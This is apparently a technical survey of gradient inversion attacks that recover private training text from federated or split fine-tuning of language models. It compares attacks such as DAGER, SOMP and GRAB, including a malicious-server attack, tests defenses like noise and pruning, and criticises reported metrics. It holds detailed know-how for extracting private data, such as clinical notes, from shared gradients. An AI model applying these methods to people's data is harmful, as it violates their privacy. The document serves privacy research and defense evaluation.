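The two Enron baseline perplexities, 11.05 and 62.44, are far apart. Feng and colleagues, who report the lower figure, trained on 800 short sentences. Rashid and colleagues used the bodies of whole emails, spread over many clients, and measured perplexity on 125 samples without sensitive details. The lower figure for short sentences is surprising, since shorter texts usually give higher perplexities because the model has less context to work with. The averaging method can also matter. If two emails have losses of 2 and 6, the exponential of the average loss is 55, but the average of the two perplexities is 205, because the harder email accounts for most of the total. Rashid and colleagues report an "average perplexity", which may be the second kind of average.

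Converting between the two scores is also a quick way to find misprints. Feng and colleagues report a loss of 2.99 and a perplexity of 11.88 for Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned on news text under GHOST. But $e^{2.99}$ is 19.9. The smaller Gemma-2-2b has the same loss in the same column, with a perplexity of 19.87, so the loss for Gemma-2-9b was probably copied from there. For GPT-2 with pruned gradients, the reported loss of 2.91 does not match the perplexity of 8.90 either, which corresponds to a loss of 2.19.

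### Different tokenizers

Perplexity is an average per token, and models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. For an English web text of 8,192 bytes, *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a paper on models that read raw bytes, counts 1,732 tokens for Llama 3.2, or 4.73 bytes per token. Suppose another model cuts the text into 2,400 tokens, and both models assign the whole text a probability of $2^{-8192}$. They predict the text equally well, but the perplexities are very different:

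$$2^{8192/1732} = 26.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{8192/2400} = 10.7$$

If two models have the same total loss on a text, the one that splits it into more tokens has the lower perplexity. On the Enron sentences, Feng and colleagues' undefended models had perplexities of 3.42 for Llama-2-7b and 6.45 for Llama-3-8b, though Llama 3 is newer and generally stronger. Part of the reason may be that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Llama 2 has 32,000. A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

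Bits per byte solves this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the model:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{n}{B}\cdot\log_2 \text{PPL}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $B$ the number of bytes. In the example, both models score exactly 1. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well language models fit different kinds of text, uses this score whenever the models' vocabularies differ. Converting a published perplexity to this score also requires the token and byte counts of the test text.

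Converting to bits per byte also matters when comparing damage across models. A loss gap of 0.55 nats per token is 0.17 bits per byte at 4.73 bytes per token, but 0.23 at 3.4. The same ratio of perplexities can therefore mean different amounts of harm in GPT-2 and Llama. Perplexity is enough for comparing one model with and without a defense on the same text, because the token counts are equal.

Bits per byte still reflects the tokenizer as well as the model. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing. A model that guesses uniformly needs $\log_2|V|$ bits for each token. As the vocabulary grows, each token takes more bits and the text has fewer tokens, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. This happens because common tokenizers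 build their vocabularies from real text and give frequent strings their own tokens, so even a uniform guess over the tokens favors ordinary text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can avoid this if it also gives equal predictions equal scores and gives only the true distribution the best score. Bits per byte therefore fairly measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but not how much of that the model learned.

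### Perplexities in the millions

Some of the perplexities that Feng and colleagues report for models before fine-tuning are too high for any of these reasons to account for.

| Model | Vocabulary (a uniform guess scores this) | Before fine-tuning | After undefended fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 3,540 | 11.05 |
| Llama-2-7b | 32,000 | 7.36 million | 3.42 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 256,000 | 619 billion | 3.47 |

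On the Enron sentences, perplexity was 230 times that of a uniform guess for Llama-2-7b and about 2.4 million times that of a uniform guess for Gemma-2-9b. Pretrained models should do far better than a uniform guess on ordinary English emails. Even GPT-2's perplexity of 3,540 is implausibly high for such text.

One possible explanation is that the loss included the padding added to short sentences. A pretrained model has not learned to predict a run of padding after a sentence and may give it an extremely low probability. Suppose half of the scored positions were padding with a loss of 28 each, and the real words had a loss of 4. The average would be 16, which is a perplexity of 8.9 million. Fine-tuning would quickly teach the model to predict padding almost perfectly. If the loss on padding then fell to about 0 and the loss on words to 2.5, the average would be 1.25 and the perplexity 3.5.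 Both perplexities are close to the reported figures for Llama-2-7b, but this does not confirm the explanation, because the inputs were chosen to show that it can work.

Feng and colleagues do not explain the high starting perplexities or say how they treated padding, so the cause is unknown. They rounded the weights of the Llama and Gemma models to 4 bits, which could have caused errors, but they did not do this to GPT-2, and its starting perplexity is also too high. They suggest that the Llama 3 models start lower because they may have seen the datasets during pretraining, but Llama-3-8b's starting value of 263 is still poor for a model of that size.

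If padding was the cause, it would also affect the comparison between defended and undefended models. With half the positions padded and easy to predict, a loss gap of 1.0 on real words would appear as 0.5. Whatever the cause, the starting values are not a usable baseline, because almost any fine-tuned model looks good compared with 7.36 million, even one that a defense has badly damaged.

### What the scores leave out

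Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, but a user may care more about the text the model writes. Feng and colleagues had ten volunteers rate 50 generated texts from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance to the topic. The models trained with GHOST averaged 3.86 for fluency and the undefended models 3.55, although GHOST had made perplexity worse. With so few texts, the difference could be chance. It could also be that a moderate rise in perplexity barely affects how fluent the output seems, or that the ratings were too coarse to detect the damage.

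An average over tokens also hides harm to rare words. *Paloma* points out that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte. Suppose drug names make up 2% of the tokens in a set of medical notes, and a defense raises the loss on them from 4 to 8, making the probability the model gives each name about 55 times lower. The average loss rises by only 0.08 and perplexity by 8%. Reporting the loss on important words separately would reveal the problem.

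Rare classes cause the same trouble for classifiers. If 2% of messages to a clinic are urgent, a model that never predicts "urgent" has an accuracy of 0.98. Its F1 is 0.99 if "not urgent" is the positive class and 0 if "urgent" is. Its macro F1 of 0.49 partly reflects the problem, but the clinic needs to know the recall on urgent messages, which is 0.

Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on tasks, either. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with task scores across 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation was −0.30 for math problems, −0.28 for one set of programming tasks and 0.02 for judging grammar, where a strong link would be close to −1. They suggest that much of the loss on a correct answer comes from its form, and that a model can get better at predicting the form without getting better at choosing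 the answer. These models differed in their tokenizers, not their defenses, so the correlations may be stronger when only the defense changes. But a model fine-tuned on emails could likewise lower its perplexity by learning how emails are laid out.

Instruction following needs its own test, as do skills that aren't in the fine-tuning text. Noise in the gradients can change weights that a model also uses for arithmetic or translation, and a test on held-out emails would probably miss the damage. Researchers need to use the same prompts for the undefended and defended runs, because a change of format could easily affect scores more than the defense does. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave Mixtral-8x7B the same science questions in two common formats, and its accuracy was 57% in one and 81% in the other.

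## How far does the recovery figure depend on the attack and the training set-up?

The amount of text that leaks from an undefended model depends heavily on the attack used. *FedSpy-LLM* compares several attacks on the same BERT model. With one short sentence per gradient, the oldest attack reached a ROUGE-1 of 58.6 out of 100, and one from 2024 reached 99.6. With eight clinical notes per gradient, the oldest reached 4.3 and the best reached 50.9. Someone who tried only the oldest attack could easily conclude that batching eight notes together protects their text.

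### Matching the gradient

The oldest attack in that comparison is DLG, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. It adjusts random vectors until their gradient resembles the observed one. TAG, which Deng and colleagues published in 2021, uses the same procedure but adds the absolute differences between the two gradients to the distance measure, so that a few very large entries matter less.

Both attacks recover words better than word order, and may return "nice weather is" for "weather is nice". Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, dealt with this by bringing in a second language model, GPT-2, as a judge of what looks like English. Their attack alternates between two kinds of step. After a run of ordinary gradient matching, it tries random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase, and keeps a rearrangement if it lowers

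$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$$

The first term measures how badly the gradients match. The second is GPT-2's average loss per token on the guessed text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is the logarithm of perplexity. If $\alpha$ is too high, the attack produces fluent text that has little to do with the gradient.

On average, LAMP recovered five times as many word pairs as earlier attacks, and it was the first attack on text models to work on batches of more than one sentence. Some of those word pairs may come more from the English patterns GPT-2 has learned than from the gradient, which is another reason to estimate how many guessing alone would recover.

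GRAB, a 2024 attack by Feng and colleagues, does not use the second model. It goes through a sentence position by position, tries each recovered token there, and keeps the four arrangements whose gradients match best. The result becomes the starting point for another round of gradient matching. GRAB runs five rounds of 2,000 matching steps each, whereas the earlier attacks stop after 2,000 to 2,500 steps by default. Feng and colleagues also tried running the earlier attacks for 10,000 steps, but those attacks stopped improving long before the end.

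### Testing words against the gradient

DAGER, which Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, uses algebra instead of gradual adjustment. An attention layer multiplies its input $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get an output $Y$. The gradient for such a layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

$Z$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the batch, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the tokens' input vectors.

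Suppose each word's vector had only three entries and the text had two words. Every column of the gradient would lie in the plane that contains the two words' vectors, so an attacker could discard every word in the vocabulary whose vector lies outside that plane. In real models the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the vectors of a short text span only a small part of that space, so almost no wrong word passes this test. In GPT-2 the attacker also learns each word's position, because the model adds a position vector to the word's vector before the first attention layer.

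To assemble sentences, DAGER repeats the test at the second layer. In a GPT-type model, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can add one token to a partial sentence, compute the new vector, and drop the token if the vector fails the test. In BERT, each vector also depends on later tokens, so the attacker can't check a partial sentence. In the worst case, the attacker must try $|V|^P$ sequences for a text of $P$ tokens.

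DAGER is the attack behind the ROUGE-1 scores of 0.87 to 1.00 that Feng and colleagues measured in 2026 on single sentences from GPT-2 and Llama models. Its main limit is the number of tokens in a batch. Once that number reaches the number of entries in the model's vectors, the tokens can fill the whole vector space, and every word in the vocabulary then passes the attack's test. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so a batch of two 512-token film reviews can have too many tokens.

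The attack in *FedSpy-LLM* combines the two approaches. It adjusts vectors to match the gradient, as DLG does, but penalizes any vector that falls outside the space spanned by the gradient's columns. It then orders the recovered tokens one position at a time, choosing the token that brings the partial sentence's gradient closest in direction to the observed gradient. With four film-review sentences on BERT, the ordering step left ROUGE-1 at 76.9 but raised ROUGE-2 from 8.3 to 63.2.

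### Larger batches and longer texts

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from *FedSpy-LLM* for undefended BERT-base with frozen embeddings. CoLA sentences typically have 5 to 9 words, and Rotten Tomatoes sentences, from film reviews, typically have 14 to 27. The clinical notes, from the MIMIC-III hospital database, are longer.

| Attack | CoLA, batch of 1 | CoLA, batch of 8 | Film reviews, 1 | Film reviews, 8 | Clinical notes, 1 | Clinical notes, 8 |
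|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 58.6 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 4.3 |
| TAG | 78.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 22.1 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| LAMP | 83.9 | 35.8 | 62.7 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 6.8 |
| DAGER | 99.6 | 63.6 | 99.4 | 32.3 | 85.5 | 22.4 |
| FedSpy-LLM | 94.5 | 79.8 | 91.6 | 61.9 | 86.6 | 50.9 |

DLG scores about 20 on the film reviews whether the batch has one sentence or eight. It probably gets that score from common words alone, so LAMP's 20.2 at a batch of eight is not evidence of a leak. DAGER scores highest on single short sentences, but its score then drops quickly because BERT is the kind of model it works worst on. The clinical notes differ from the other two datasets in both length and task. The model was trained to predict words on the notes and to classify the others, so the notes' lower scores can't be attributed to length alone.

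On GPT-2, DAGER still works with many more sentences. Its ROUGE-1 on CoLA was 100 with 16 sentences, 86.3 with 64 and 24.2 with 128. On clinical notes, it fell from 71.2 with 16 notes to 1.9 with 64. The FedSpy-LLM attack still scored 20.2 on 128 notes, but someone guessing common words might do as well, and its ROUGE-2 was only 7.6. The ROUGE-L scores look unreliable, because DAGER scored 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for 16 CoLA sentences but 63.7 on ROUGE-L, even though a sentence with every word pair right is almost certainly the original.

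Large batches protect text because they mix many sentences into one gradient. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, try to unmix them. Their attack has three stages:

1. It splits the first attention layer's gradient into the parts that belong to the layer's separate heads, which process the text in parallel. It scores every word in the vocabulary on how well it fits these parts and keeps the best 960 for a single text, or 3,200 for a batch of 16 or more.
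2. It builds many candidate sentences from these words, favoring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
3. It computes the gradient $g_i$ that each candidate would have produced and looks for a small set $S$ of candidates that together explain the observed gradient:

$$g_{\text{mix}} \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i, \qquad |S| \le B$$

Here $B$ is the batch size. The attack picks the candidate whose gradient is best aligned with the observed one, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next candidate by comparing against the remainder. After each pick it re-estimates all the weights $\alpha_i$. This method, orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing. When Li and Li removed one component of the attack at a time, removing this stage weakened the attack most, especially with larger batches and longer texts.

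They tested it on IMDB film reviews cut off at 512 tokens, using undefended gradients from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each cell lists ROUGE-1, then ROUGE-2.

| Attack | 1 review | 2 reviews | 4 reviews | 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 7.6 | 5.1 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| GRAB | 46.1 / 33.4 | 38.1 / 21.7 | 33.1 / 9.2 | 19.7 / 2.0 |
| DAGER | 99.2 / 94.3 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 69.3 / 39.2 |
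| SOMP | 99.5 / 96.5 | 98.3 / 93.6 | 94.4 / 89.3 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

DAGER could reconstruct a single long review, so length alone doesn't protect a text. It did worse when two reviews shared a gradient. The limit on the number of tokens can't explain this, because GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries and two reviews have at most 1,024 tokens. Li and Li's examples suggest that DAGER did worse because it tends to merge reviews that begin alike and to repeat plausible words.

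On the same batch of eight reviews, SOMP reached a ROUGE-1 of 88.4 and LAMP reached 1.3. A page of common English words would probably score higher than 1.3, so LAMP had failed.

For a batch of 16, Li and Li report scores of 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER. They label these ROUGE-L, but the scores are probably ROUGE-2, because the SOMP and DAGER scores they label ROUGE-L for batches of four and eight IMDB reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix. They also report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews.

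SOMP's score depends on how much computing the attacker uses. With eight reviews on GPT-J, it scored 37.1 when it kept two candidate sentences at each step of the search, 59.9 with four, and 79.3 with twelve. On GPT-2, the attack took between 11 and 22 minutes for a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card. A real attacker could run a much wider search, so published figures for large batches are more likely to understate the leak than to overstate it.

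Larger models also seem to leak more. On batches of 64 CoLA sentences, the FedSpy-LLM attack had a ROUGE-1 of 52.3 against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 69.1 against the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's longer vectors make tokens easier to tell apart, which would explain the difference. Most other results come from much smaller models.

### Several local steps

In FedAvg the server sees only the total change in a client's weights, which for $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ is

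$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(w_\tau)$$

An attack that treats $\Delta w$ as one gradient computed at the starting weights $w_0$ makes a small error that grows with the number of steps.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, measured this effect on small image classifiers. They scored the reconstructed images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original. An attack built for single gradients scored 15.0 decibels after 100 local steps and 12.3 after 250. Their own attack, which estimates the path the weights took and averages gradients from several points along it, scored 26.5 and 23.2. Both attacks did worse after more steps, but theirs still scored far higher after 250 steps than the single-gradient attack did after 100.

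Li and Li ran SOMP on GPT-2 with Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The clients trained in batches of four with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

| Passes over the client's data | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| 20 | 95.7 | 94.4 |

A second run with the same settings as the ten-pass row had a ROUGE-1 of 94.5, so differences of about a point are noise. Cutting the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ raised ROUGE-1 to 99.8, and training in batches of 16 raised it to 99.5. Batches of two, which mean more steps per pass, lowered it to 93.3. Recovery seems to depend on how far the weights move from their starting values. If they barely move, the total change is almost a multiple of the first gradient.

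The algebra behind DAGER and SOMP also helps explain why drift matters so little. If the embeddings stay frozen, the first attention layer receives the same vectors for a sentence at every local step. Each step's gradient is $Z^{\top}$ times some matrix, and so is the sum over all steps, so the words in the text still pass the test when it is applied to the total change.

Local training can still protect a client that has a lot of text, because the update covers every sentence the client trained on. The token count that matters is then that of the whole dataset, not one small batch. This experiment shows that local steps alone offer little protection, but Li and Li don't state how many sentences each client held, so we can't tell how much a client with thousands of documents would leak.

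### Small adapters and LoRA

When clients fine-tune only small added parts of a model, they send far fewer numbers, and this reduces leakage. *FedSpy-LLM* tests two such methods with four CoLA sentences per batch: SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, and FedAdapter, which trains small layers inserted into the model. On GPT-2, DAGER's ROUGE-1 fell from 100 with full fine-tuning to 58.2 with SLoRA and 45.3 with FedAdapter. On Llama-2-7b, it fell from 100 to 48.7 and 38.1. The FedSpy-LLM attack scored slightly higher on Llama-2-7b, with 55.7 for SLoRA and 41.1 for FedAdapter.

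The size of the LoRA matrices, called the rank, explains part of this. A LoRA gradient has only as many useful columns as the rank. If the batch has more tokens than the rank, these columns can't cover all the tokens' vectors, and correct words fail DAGER's test. Typical ranks lie between 1 and 64, as Sami and colleagues point out, so even a batch of four 17-token sentences, with 68 tokens, exceeds them.

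Sami and colleagues get around the limit with MineGrad, an attack by a malicious server. The server puts very large values in the model's position vectors and sets the LoRA matrices so that the token at one chosen position dominates each gradient column. A single layer reveals at most as many tokens as the rank, but the server can target different positions in different layers, so rank 2 with several layers worked as well as rank 16 with one. On RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, with rank 4 and texts of 16 tokens, ROUGE-L was 1.0 on all five datasets. With 64 texts in a batch, between 42% and 52% of tokens were still recoverable.

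The tampered model is useless for its real task, so a client that watches its training loss could notice the tampering. But the attack needs only one round, so the server may already have recovered the text by then. These results don't apply to an honest-but-curious server, against which a low rank still helps protect the text.

Adapters can be weaker than LoRA if one of them sits right after the embedding layer. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack this design with a method they call UTR. An adapter first squeezes each vector through a narrow layer of neurons, each with weights $w$ and a bias $b$. If a single input vector $v$ activates a neuron, then

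$$\frac{\nabla w}{\nabla b} = v$$

The attacker divides one gradient by the other to recover the input. If several inputs activate the neuron, the ratio is a weighted mixture of them. The attacker collects the mixtures from all the neurons and tests which vocabulary words fit. The attacker then builds sentences from those words and checks them using a second adapter deeper in the model.

The attack can identify at most as many tokens as the narrow layer has neurons. In the main experiments this layer was half as wide as the model's vectors, which gave it 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Rotten Tomatoes, the attack's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores against GPT2-Large fell from 100 with 32 sentences in a batch to 0 with 64. Against Qwen, both scores were 100 even with 128. The number of neurons is a better explanation for this difference than GPT-2's one-directional attention,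 which Chen and colleagues suggest made the larger batches harder, because Qwen has one-directional attention too.

These perfect scores are less general than they look. The adapter was wide, at half the vector length, and recovery dropped as Chen and colleagues made it narrower. They also used only the first two transformer layers of each model. Their ROUGE formula measures recall, so extra words in the output do not lower the score. The attack does not directly apply to LoRA.

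### What the attacker is given

Many published scores rely on information that a real server may not have.

For classifiers, DLG, TAG and LAMP assume the attacker knows the correct label of each private sentence. With two classes, an attacker without the labels would have to try 16 combinations for four sentences but over four billion for 32. SOMP instead gives every candidate sentence the same made-up label. With two classes this barely affects the attack, because a wrong label only reverses and rescales the candidate's gradient, and the weights $\alpha_i$ can be negative. With more classes, a wrong label can change the gradient's direction in other ways, and Li and Li argue only that the effect is small. Next-word training avoids the problem because the text is its own label.

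An attacker who knows the exact length of each sentence knows how many positions to fill. GRAB can work without the lengths by treating the padding token as another candidate word. If padding fits best at some position, the sentence has probably ended.

If the client trains with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, the attacker can't reproduce the client's gradient even with the right text. Earlier attacks were tested with dropout off. GRAB treats the pattern of switched-off parts as another unknown and adjusts it along with the text, assuming that the attacker knows the dropout rate. Dropout on the embeddings should also disturb DAGER's test, because the vectors entering the first attention layer would no longer match the embedding table exactly. Dropout doesn't protect models that people usually fine-tune without it.

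If clients train the embeddings, the embedding gradient directly reveals which words their text contains. Attacks that don't read off this set of words can still benefit, because they can try to match the embedding gradient along with the others. Freezing the embeddings removes this gradient, but DAGER, SOMP and the FedSpy-LLM attack work from the attention layers and don't need it.

Feng and colleagues found that GRAB beat the best earlier attack by up to 28.9 points with dropout off and trainable embeddings, and by up to 48.5 points with dropout on and frozen embeddings. The easier first set-up had made the earlier attacks look more effective than they would be against an ordinary client.

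The assumptions can also lower a recovery score. A weak search, too few steps or an attack designed for another kind of model will produce low recovery even from a gradient that leaks a lot. All the attacks above except MineGrad assume that the server sees one client's update by itself and follows the protocol.

### When the server runs part of the model

In split learning, the client keeps only the first and last layers of a model, and the server runs the layers in between. The client sends the server activations, the vectors its first layers compute from the text, and the two sides also exchange gradients, so the server can attack either signal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, fine-tuned GPT2-Large, Llama3.2-1b and Qwen2-1.5b this way on four datasets, including math problems and dialogue summaries. One attack trains a network on public text to turn activations back into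 words. Without a defense, it scored between 64 and 91, apparently on ROUGE-L. TAG and LAMP, which use the gradients, scored between 72 and 96. They target the labels, which in next-word training are the text itself shifted by one token. The server also benefits from knowing the public model the client started from, because fine-tuning changes the client's layers only a little. It can pass its own output through that model's original last layers and read off much of the private text.

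## What do noise, pruning and frozen layers protect, and what do they cost?

As a defense, a client can add random noise to its gradient, send only the largest entries, or leave the most revealing part of the model untrained. Zhu and colleagues suggested noise and pruning in 2019, when they published their attack. Each defense makes some attacks fail, but much of the protection disappears once the attacker accounts for the defense.

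### What the client changes

A client that adds noise usually clips the gradient first. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen limit $C$, the client shrinks it to that length, and then adds an independent random number to every entry:

$$\tilde g = g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets the tradeoff between privacy and utility. With noise, even the correct text no longer reproduces the gradient the attacker observes. The noise partly cancels out over many training steps, so the model can still learn. Clipping keeps a text with an unusually large gradient from standing out above the noise. It hides almost nothing by itself, because it multiplies every entry by the same number and leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

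A client that prunes sets the smallest entries in its update to zero and sends the rest. Engineers developed this kind of compression to save bandwidth, and training often still works because the few largest entries account for most of the change to the model.

A client that freezes the embeddings trains all of the model except the table of word vectors, so it sends no gradient for that table.

### Noise on single sentences

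Balunović and colleagues tested LAMP on noisy gradients from BERT, each computed on one CoLA sentence. They also fine-tuned BERT for two epochs at each noise level to measure how much the noise reduced its performance. LAMP has two versions, which differ in how they compare the gradient of the candidate text with the observed gradient. One compares their directions layer by layer, using cosine similarity, and the other adds up their squared and absolute differences. In 2024 Feng and colleagues also trained BERT on CoLA for two epochs with noise, but they clipped the gradients before adding it.

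| Noise level | ROUGE-1, LAMP (cosine) | ROUGE-1, LAMP (differences) | MCC, Balunović and colleagues | MCC, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 0.557 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 0.551 | 0.74 |
| 0.002 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 0.526 | 0.68 |
| 0.005 | 43.3 | 73.5 | 0.464 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 69.6 | 0.364 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.25 |

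With noise of 0.01, the cosine version scored only 2.0 on ROUGE-2, while the other version scored 29.4 and still recovered 69.6% on ROUGE-1. Even DLG scored 56.4 on ROUGE-1. Testing only the cosine version would therefore wrongly suggest that this noise removes most of the leak. The cosine version gives every layer the same weight, so layers where noise drowns out the gradient probably distort its score. The other version gives more weight to layers with large gradients.

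The two groups' undefended models had very different scores, but noise reduced those scores by a similar proportion. At a noise level of 0.01, Balunović and colleagues' model kept 65% of its undefended MCC and Feng and colleagues' kept 66%. This loss of about a third came with a drop in the best ROUGE-1 from 89.6 to 69.6. Feng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tolerates so little noise because a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, so its gradients on a new task are small.

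The noise also protects less than its total size suggests. Suppose a client trains 86 million entries of BERT, clips the gradient to a length of exactly 1, and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.001$. The noise then has a length of about $0.001 \times \sqrt{86{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.3$, so it is nine times as long as the gradient. But suppose the attacker guesses the right sentence and computes $u$, the direction of that sentence's clean gradient. The overlap between $u$ and the noisy gradient is

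$$u\cdot\tilde g = u\cdot g + \sigma\, u\cdot z = 1 + 0.001\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is a single draw from a standard normal distribution. Nearly all the noise lies in directions that are irrelevant to this comparison, so a correct guess is easy to confirm. Even at $\sigma = 0.05$ the overlap would be $1 \pm 0.05$. What the noise mainly does is make the search harder, because an attacker who starts from random vectors has little signal to follow at first. A better search can therefore get more text out of the same noisy gradient.

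Feng and colleagues improved the search by estimating the noise. The attacker runs an arbitrary text through the model and compares the length of the resulting gradient with the length of the client's gradient. A large gap suggests that the client added noise, and the attacker then rescales its own gradients to match. They plot the results and describe the recovery as substantial at almost every noise level. At a noise level of 0.05, the attack did better without its method for estimating dropout, because the noise disrupted that estimate. The model had lost two-thirds of its MCC at that level, and the differential privacy ε was still above two million, too high for a meaningful formal guarantee.

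### Pruning, and attacks that expect it

Pruning initially appears to offer a better tradeoff between privacy and utility. When Balunović and colleagues zeroed 95% of the gradient's entries, MCC fell only from 0.557 to 0.515, while LAMP's ROUGE-1 fell from 89.6 to 39.0 and its ROUGE-2 from 51.9 to 5.8.

Feng and colleagues ran a similar test with embeddings frozen and dropout on, which is closer to how clients train. They attacked the pruned gradients with LAMP and two versions of GRAB, one that ignored the pruning and one that accounted for it. Without pruning, the MCC was 0.77 and GRAB's ROUGE-1 was 87.7.

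| Entries set to zero | MCC | ROUGE-1, LAMP (cosine) | ROUGE-1, GRAB ignoring the pruning | ROUGE-1, GRAB accounting for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 27.9 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

The version of the attack that ignores pruning looks for a text whose gradient matches the observed one in every entry, including the zeros. No text, including the correct one, has such a gradient, so the search recovers almost nothing.

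However, the attacker can see from the zeros which entries the client removed. GRAB can set the same entries to zero in the gradient of each candidate text and compare only the rest. Even after 99% pruning, about 860,000 entries remain, which is enough to identify a short sentence. Pruning at that level reduced the model's MCC by 42% but lowered recovery by less than two points, which is within the variation between runs.

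An adaptive attack takes the client's defense into account. A low recovery score from an attack that isn't adaptive mostly shows how poorly that attack handles a defense it wasn't designed for. Adapting to pruning takes no inside knowledge, because anyone who receives the gradient can see the zeros. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes another way of altering gradients, also lists GRAB and DAGER as attacks that still work on pruned gradients.

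Attackers can often adapt easily. In Feng and colleagues' test, TAG scored 0.2 on ROUGE-1 at 75% pruning. Wu and colleagues changed TAG to compare only the nonzero gradient entries, and it scored 43.3 at 99% pruning on the same dataset, compared with 51.2 on undefended gradients. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the change to TAG probably explains most of the gap.

### Training a network on defended gradients

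Wu and colleagues made the same point in 2022 with an attack that learns to counter a defense from examples. The attacker collects text that resembles the client's, computes a gradient for each text, and applies the client's defense to it. The attacker then trains a network on thousands of these examples to predict the text from the defended gradient. The full gradient is too large to feed into a network, so the attacker first adds its entries together in random groups, which shrinks BERT's gradient to 1% of its size. Training took about three hours on a consumer graphics card.

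In the BERT test, the attacker had 8,551 CoLA training sentences to learn from, and the client had 1,000 different ones. The embeddings were frozen, and each gradient came from one sentence. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Defense | TAG | Trained network | Network trained on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 65.2 | 45.9 |
| 99% pruning | 43.3 | 60.1 | 35.7 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 33.8 |
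| Signs only | 8.8 | 69.9 | 49.1 |

In the last row, the client sends only the sign of each entry. This discards all information about size, yet the trained network scored slightly higher than with full gradients. The gap on ROUGE-2 was similar, at 49.8 against 44.5. On a small three-layer model that Wu and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, TAG scored 71.9 with full gradients and 100 with signs. They had rewritten TAG's distance measure for this defense, and they think the new measure happened to work better. Discarding information can therefore raise a recovery score if the attack was using that information poorly.

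An attacker may not have thousands of similar sentences, so Wu and colleagues also tested one that had only word frequencies. It drew words at random in those proportions and trained its network on the resulting text. On CoLA this lowered the scores, but the network still recovered word pairs far better than TAG, with a ROUGE-2 of 23.1 against 6.9 under 99% pruning. On the Wikipedia text, the network trained on random text did better than the one trained on real sentences under every defense, perhaps because it could not learn to guess words from the usual phrasing.

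These tests cover one text per gradient, and the network would have to grow for larger batches. Wu and colleagues also did not measure how much each defense reduces the model's utility.

### Freezing the word table

Gupta and colleagues tested pruning, noise and freezing against an attack that starts by reading the embedding gradient. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in batches of 16 sentences and counted how many of the batch's tokens the attacker could identify. They added noise with DP-SGD, the usual training method for differential privacy, which first clips each example's gradient separately. A smaller value of the setting ε means more noise.

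| Defense | Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% pruning | 12.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% pruning | 15.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 99.99% pruning | 19.21 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Noise, ε = 15 | 11.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Noise, ε = 10 | 12.86 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Noise, ε = 5 | 14.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
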